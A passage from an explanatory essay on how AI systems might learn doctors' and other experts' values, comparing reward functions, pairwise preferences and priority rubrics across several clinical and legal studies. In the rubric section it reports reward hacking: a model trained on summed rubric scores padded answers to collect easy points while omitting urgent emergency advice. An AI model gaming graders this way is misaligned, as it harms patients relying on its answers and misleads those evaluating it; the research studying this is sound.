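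2. He mixes these pairs with ordinary cases and shows some of them twice, to find out how often she slips.
3. He gives her a different task with the same two features, such as filling a clinic list.

If waiting time is what matters to her, the outside patient should get the kidney. A weighted model fitted to her records can't predict whether she will choose that patient, because the records show only the combined effect of the two features. The clinic list then tests the accounts against each other. The priority account predicts that the feature that decided the first task will also decide this one. A ranking of kidney patients gives no prediction about clinic appointments, and a modeller who fits a separate reward function to each task can accommodate either result. The test would show which feature carries over, but not why. She might favour her own hospital's patients out of loyalty, or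 because she can follow them up more easily.

### Does the difference matter?

Some economists would say that they shouldn't use a model of choice to describe what goes on in anyone's head. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this position in an essay on "mindless economics". In their view, saying that someone maximises a utility function means only that her choices follow a certain pattern. Evidence from psychology or brain scans may inspire a new model, but only choices can count for or against it. On this view, if a reward function and a set of priorities lead to the same decisions in every situation, economists have nothing left to disagree about.

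This saves researchers from arguing about differences that no decision could reveal, and it is often good enough. A hospital can forecast how many scans it will need next month without knowing whether its doctors dread missing tumours or order scans out of habit. But if the hospital plans to change something, it needs to know which is true. Better statistics on how rare tumours are might persuade a doctor who overestimates the risk, but would do little for one who acts out of habit.

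Economists face this problem too. Rawat and Rust distinguish models that summarise behaviour from models used to infer the preferences behind it, and illustrate the second kind with Danish car taxes. Denmark had taxed new cars very heavily for so long that researchers could learn little from its records about the effects of a lower tax. They therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax and simulated the alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept such a model without believing that anyone has a utility function in her head, so a behaviourist has reason to care which model still predicts choices when conditions change.

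Behaviourism is less adequate for someone who wants to help the doctor. She would make the same decisions in every environment whether she wanted her patients to recover or wanted them to stay ill and kept failing, but what counts as helping her depends on which she wants.

Dietrich and List, who defend mentalism, reply that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Choices may be most of the evidence economists have, but it doesn't follow that economics is only about choices. Economists can also collect other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons.

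Dietrich and List have also worked out how reasons could produce preferences. In their theory, options have properties, and only some of these motivate a person at any time. She compares two options by their motivating properties, using a fixed ranking of sets of properties, which Dietrich and List call a weighing relation. Suppose that surgery would relieve the hip patient's pain, that going home would preserve his independence, and that the doctor's weighing relation puts independence above pain relief. If both properties motivate her, she sends him home. If only pain relief motivates her, perhaps because the next patient already lives in a nursing home, she operates. Her preference has changed even though her weighing relation is the same.

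They prove that, given a technical assumption about which sets of properties can motivate someone, a person's changing preferences fit this pattern if and only if they meet two conditions:

- If two options have exactly the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them.
- If a further property begins to motivate her but neither option has it, her preference between them stays the same.

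The theory combines the preference and priority accounts. The doctor has preferences, but they come from what she attends to and from a lasting order among her reasons. The theory can also explain her circular kidney choices if the properties include comparisons such as "would gain at least 3 more life years than the other patient".

A behaviourist can object that this theory is as flexible as the trivial reward function. Someone who sees only the doctor's choices could explain any change of mind by saying that different properties had begun to motivate her. The objection is much weaker if researchers find out separately what motivates her, such as from the boxes she opens or the reasons she gives beforehand. They can then check whether a single weighing relation fits all her decisions. If that relation also predicts new decisions better than a model fitted to her choices alone, Gul and Pesendorfer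 would have a reason to use it, whatever they think about minds.

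## What should an AI system that learns from experts record?

A hospital that wants an AI system to learn from its doctors has to decide what to record. The reward account requires records of treatments and their outcomes, the preference account requires doctors' comparisons between pairs of options, and the priority account requires doctors' reasons, the cues they look for and the order in which they rank considerations. These records differ in how much they cost to collect, how much they help with an unfamiliar case, and how they can mislead.

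### Treatment records and discharge notes

Hospitals already keep treatment records, so the main work is cleaning them. Deciding what to reward is harder. Many researchers reward only survival, which gives the same reward for a patient who recovers fully as for one who will need dialysis for life.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, looked for a fuller goal in discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write about a patient's whole stay. They used 25,370 intensive care stays from the Boston hospital that supplied several of the earlier studies, and proceeded in four steps:

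1. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Patients who died got 1 or 2, and survivors got 3 to 5 depending on how well they recovered. The model also estimated, from 0 to 1, how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment.
2. The researchers paired patients with different scores and treated the higher-scoring course as the preferred one.
3. They fitted a neural network that gives a reward to each four-hour step, based on 48 measurements and the doses of fluids and vasopressors. Using a Bradley–Terry formula, they adjusted it until the preferred courses tended to have higher total rewards. Pairs counted for more if their scores were far apart and their summaries informative. If two summaries rate 0.9 and 0.8 for relevance, a pair with scores of 5 and 2 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, three times the weight of a pair with scores of 5 and 4.
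4. They trained a policy to maximise this reward, using only the old records.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them (weighted kappa 0.91) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.92). That is impressive, although much of the scale depends on whether the patient survived.

The table shows how strongly patients' total reward correlated with what happened to them, for this reward and some alternatives.

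| Reward based on | Days without organ support | Death in hospital | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Organ failure and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| Vital signs | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| Summaries with shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The reward from summaries tracked recovery best, but it tracked death slightly less well than two of the others. Part of its lead on recovery came from the instructions, which told the language model to consider new dialysis and where the patient went after discharge.

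Tan and colleagues also measured how far doctors' doses were from those the policy recommended. Patients whose doses were further from the recommendation spent fewer days free of organ support, and this link was stronger than for policies trained on the other rewards. The link with deaths was about equally strong for all the policies. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

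This doesn't show that following the policy would help. The policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so if a patient unexpectedly gets worse and needs more drugs, their treatment will depart from the policy and they will also do badly. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but acknowledge that their results don't establish causation.

It is also unclear whose preferences these are. No doctor compared two patients, and the researchers wrote the five-point scale, which ranks a sudden, possibly avoidable death below a slow, inevitable one. That may be a reasonable way to grade treatment, but some families would reverse the order. The researchers took descriptions of what happened from the notes, but most of the values came from their scale.

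The fitted reward can score any unfamiliar patient whose relevant measurements are available. But it scores doses directly, so unlike a reward based only on patients' conditions, it can't score a new drug.

### Choices between two pieces of work

Pairwise choices are more expensive to collect because experts have to make them specially. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared finished work such as reports and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. That makes 1,980 comparisons for each of the seven models, or roughly a working year of one expert's time per model, unless graders saved time by ranking several models together. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the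 time at much lower cost.

Comparing answers can still take experts less time than scoring them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged answers to 30 legal tasks, sometimes by choosing between two answers and sometimes by scoring one against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Choosing took less than half as long. The attorneys chose the answer of higher intended quality 67% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54% of the time.

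However, the test favored comparisons. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that the researchers had produced the quality levels by prompting, so better answers were better in every respect. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric should help most in those cases.

A choice also doesn't record why the expert preferred one answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric results for two answers are enough to work out which one scores higher, but a preference between them is not enough to work out which criteria each one met. A model fitted to choices can therefore score a new answer only by its resemblance to old ones, and it may have learned to reward length or neat formatting. Asking for a reason with each choice, as Patwardhan and colleagues did, makes such mistakes easier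 to find.

### How a professional's rubric becomes a score

Rubrics come closer to recording an expert's priorities. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and a rubric for each. They rated each criterion's importance on a scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then gave it between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is usually the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

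An invented rubric for a message about severe chest pain shows what the addition does.

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Tells the user not to drive | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains possible causes | 4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests questions for a doctor | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a healthier diet | 4 | No | Yes |
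| **Score out of 26** | | **54%** | **62%** |

The second reply scores higher although it leaves out the ambulance, which matters most. The rubric keeps much of the doctor's judgement, including which considerations she has in mind and roughly how much each counts, but it loses her strict ordering because the other criteria can add up to more than the first. To put the ambulance strictly first, she would need to give it at least 17 points. Akyürek and colleagues define critical criteria as ones without which an answer fails, but their limit is 10 points per criterion and a typical rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so the total can almost never satisfy that definition.

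In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on such totals, using medical questions with automatically generated rubrics. Another AI model then graded its answers against the detailed rubrics in HealthBench and, separately, against criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. These criteria included whether an answer stated an emergency referral clearly.

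| Training method | Detailed rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Adding up criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on total scores taught the model to collect easy points. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, and changing the weights didn't help much either.

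Grouping helps because a group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the two urgent criteria in our example form one group and the other three form another, the first reply still scores 54%, but the second falls to 46%. The researchers' own method also cancels a group's points if the answer contains a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. Points still add up across groups, so a model can make up for a failed group with points from other groups. All the methods in the table left the model scoring far below where it started on the physicians' criteria. Training it to copy sample answers, with no reward, raised that score to 66.3.

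Careful checking also cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even with strong checkers, rubric-based grading favoured the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A doctor who writes a rubric has to foresee how an answer could go wrong, including in ways that no colleague would think of trying.

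### What rubrics cost, and who has to write them

Good rubrics are expensive. For *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) paid legal experts $44 to $74 per case to write a model answer and a rubric, with three experts on each case. The total was about $154,000 for 872 cases, or $177 per case. Only 649 cases passed quality checks, which brings the cost to $237 per case kept.

A rubric written for one case also doesn't cover the next case. *Health-SCORE* (2026) turns recurring criteria into reusable ones, and reports results competitive with those from training on human-written rubrics for individual cases. This seems the most promising approach for unfamiliar cases, and a criterion that applies to many cases is closer to a value in the priority account's sense.

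Some developers have language models write the criteria instead. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three models propose criteria for a medical question and a fourth keeps those that all three support. Two medical experts found the resulting criteria more relevant than a single model's list. But agreement among models is weak evidence about doctors' priorities, since models may share blind spots. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert-written ones made AI judges about 27% more accurate on one benchmark.

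Experts also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *PRBench*, a second expert accepted 93.9% of criteria as valid, but agreement between two experts grading the same answers had a kappa of only 0.59. Accepting a colleague's criterion is easy and doesn't show that the second expert would have written it or given it the same weight.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in their judgements, so few physicians can have been like the psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2 for boundaries. Most of the variance was specific to the case or unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty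 made no difference. A builder should therefore record what the expert knew about the patient, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

### A jade carver's reasons

The AI Expert Twin is an attempt to record more of an expert's thinking than a checklist can hold. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Expert Twin*, propose it as the basis for a tutor that teaches crafts and other practical skills. They divide an expert's thinking into three layers:

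- The procedural layer covers what the expert does, such as the order of steps in a carving.
- The semantic layer covers what the expert knows and attends to, such as materials, tools and signs of quality.
- The decision layer covers how the expert chooses, including rules of thumb, cues and trade-offs.

Five weights in the decision layer represent the expert's outlook: appetite for risk, drive to innovate, rigour, empathy, and preference for tradition or change. A cautious carver and an adventurous one could then give a learner different advice about the same stone, each with an explanation. For example, the tutor might tell a learner to slow down when the stone's resistance changes, because the stone could be about to fracture.

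The researchers interviewed the jade carving master Tiecheng Zhang and recorded his work from design to the teaching of apprentices. Zhang is a real expert, unlike the two carvers in Yuan's earlier illustration. The team had only begun to organise the material, and had not finished a Twin or tried a tutor with learners. The project therefore shows that researchers can collect such records, but not that the records predict Zhang's decisions or help anyone learn. The researchers also don't explain how to measure the five weights or how the weights combine to select an action.

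The weights in the Twin's "tension vector" are the same for every stone, like the two imaginary carvers' tensions. This makes them easier to use in a new case, but it leaves out the conflicts that explain where an expert's values come from in the EICM.

Interviews have another weakness, since experts often can't name the cues they use. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, proposes that systems follow experts over long periods, identify possible signals and ask the experts whether the interpretations are right. This is still a proposal. An easier first step would be to ask experts at the moment of decision what they have just noticed, before they have time to revise their account.

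### Can anyone hand over values separately?

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, gives a reason to doubt that better interviews would solve the problem. He writes about scientists who advise governments, but his argument applies to doctors too. He denies that anyone can in practice put the values behind expert work in an envelope and hand them over, for these reasons:

1. A useful list has to give the exact degree to which the expert prefers one thing to another. "I value safety" is too vague to guide a decision.
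2. Values in this sense are what an observer attributes to someone to make sense of her decisions. She need not be aware of them.
3. They cover every later consequence of a decision, not only the obvious ones.
4. They affect every choice in the work, including how to build a model or which data to use.
5. They combine with beliefs in ways that neither the expert nor an observer can fully untangle.

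His main example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, in which the modellers divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, the model could have shown whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Someone who cares a lot about that will want ten groups, while someone who cares mainly about saving lives may prefer five, so that the extra detail doesn't distract from the policy's benefits. The choice may also depend on how much each modeller cares about poverty thirty years from now. No list is likely to include all these considerations, and the number of groups is only one of many choices in the model.

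The same problem affects our ambulance criterion. A doctor might support the criterion because she thinks there is a 1% chance of a heart attack and missing one is over 99 times as bad as a needless call, or because she thinks the chance is 5% and missing one is over 19 times as bad. If a new test halves the chance, we need to know which view she holds to tell whether the criterion should stay in the rubric.

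The best reply is that a builder often needs only an approximation of the expert's values. Winsberg himself imagines an adviser who tells you whether you can cross a road before a truck arrives. If she values your life 1,234 times as much as your reaching the other side, and you value it 1,269 times as much, you can't work out exactly what she would have said if she shared your values, but you can probably trust her advice. A builder can test on new cases whether the approximation is good enough.

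He also holds that the right decision problem will always reveal someone's real values. If so, the obstacle is the number of problems a researcher would need, and a narrow task needs far fewer than a national alcohol policy. Researchers can better separate values from beliefs by stating the facts, as the kidney studies did, or by asking the doctor for her probabilities as well as her decision.

A builder also does not have to separate values from judgements before recording them. Winsberg accepts that judgements are easier to pass on, though he thinks they reveal little by themselves. A hospital can store each judgement with the case, the doctor's estimates and her reasons, and revise its account of her priorities when that account fails. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does something similar by drawing new criteria from comparisons of answers during a model's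 training. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics, which suggests that a list of criteria can be built from judgements and need not come first.

The reply works less well when a decision has wide and unpredictable consequences. Winsberg suggests that experts and the people affected might then make the choices together, although he worries about who would explain the options and who would win a dispute. This is similar to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that the people affected negotiate the standards for an AI system's role.

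### Matching the record to the task

A builder can combine these records. Pairwise choices can suggest which considerations to ask experts about, especially with a model such as Cousins and colleagues' two-stage model. Experts' reasons can show whether a fitted reward has picked up the wrong feature. For contested decisions, the builder should keep each expert's answers separate, because an average, or a single label under a standard like Forum AI's, can hide a trade-off that somebody ought to make openly.

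| Kind of task | Account that serves best | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions with clear outcomes, such as adjusting a ventilator | Reward function | Treatments, patients' conditions and results | Results can expose experts' mistakes, and the system can recalculate when a treatment's effects change. |
| One-off comparisons, such as choosing between two draft contracts | Preferences | Pairwise choices, each with a short reason | Experts can often tell which draft is better without being able to list everything that makes it so. |
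| Contested or rule-bound judgement, such as bail or the allocation of hospital beds | Priorities | Each expert's reasons, cues and rankings | Others can challenge the reasons, and a rule about what comes first can cover new cases without letting minor points outweigh it. |
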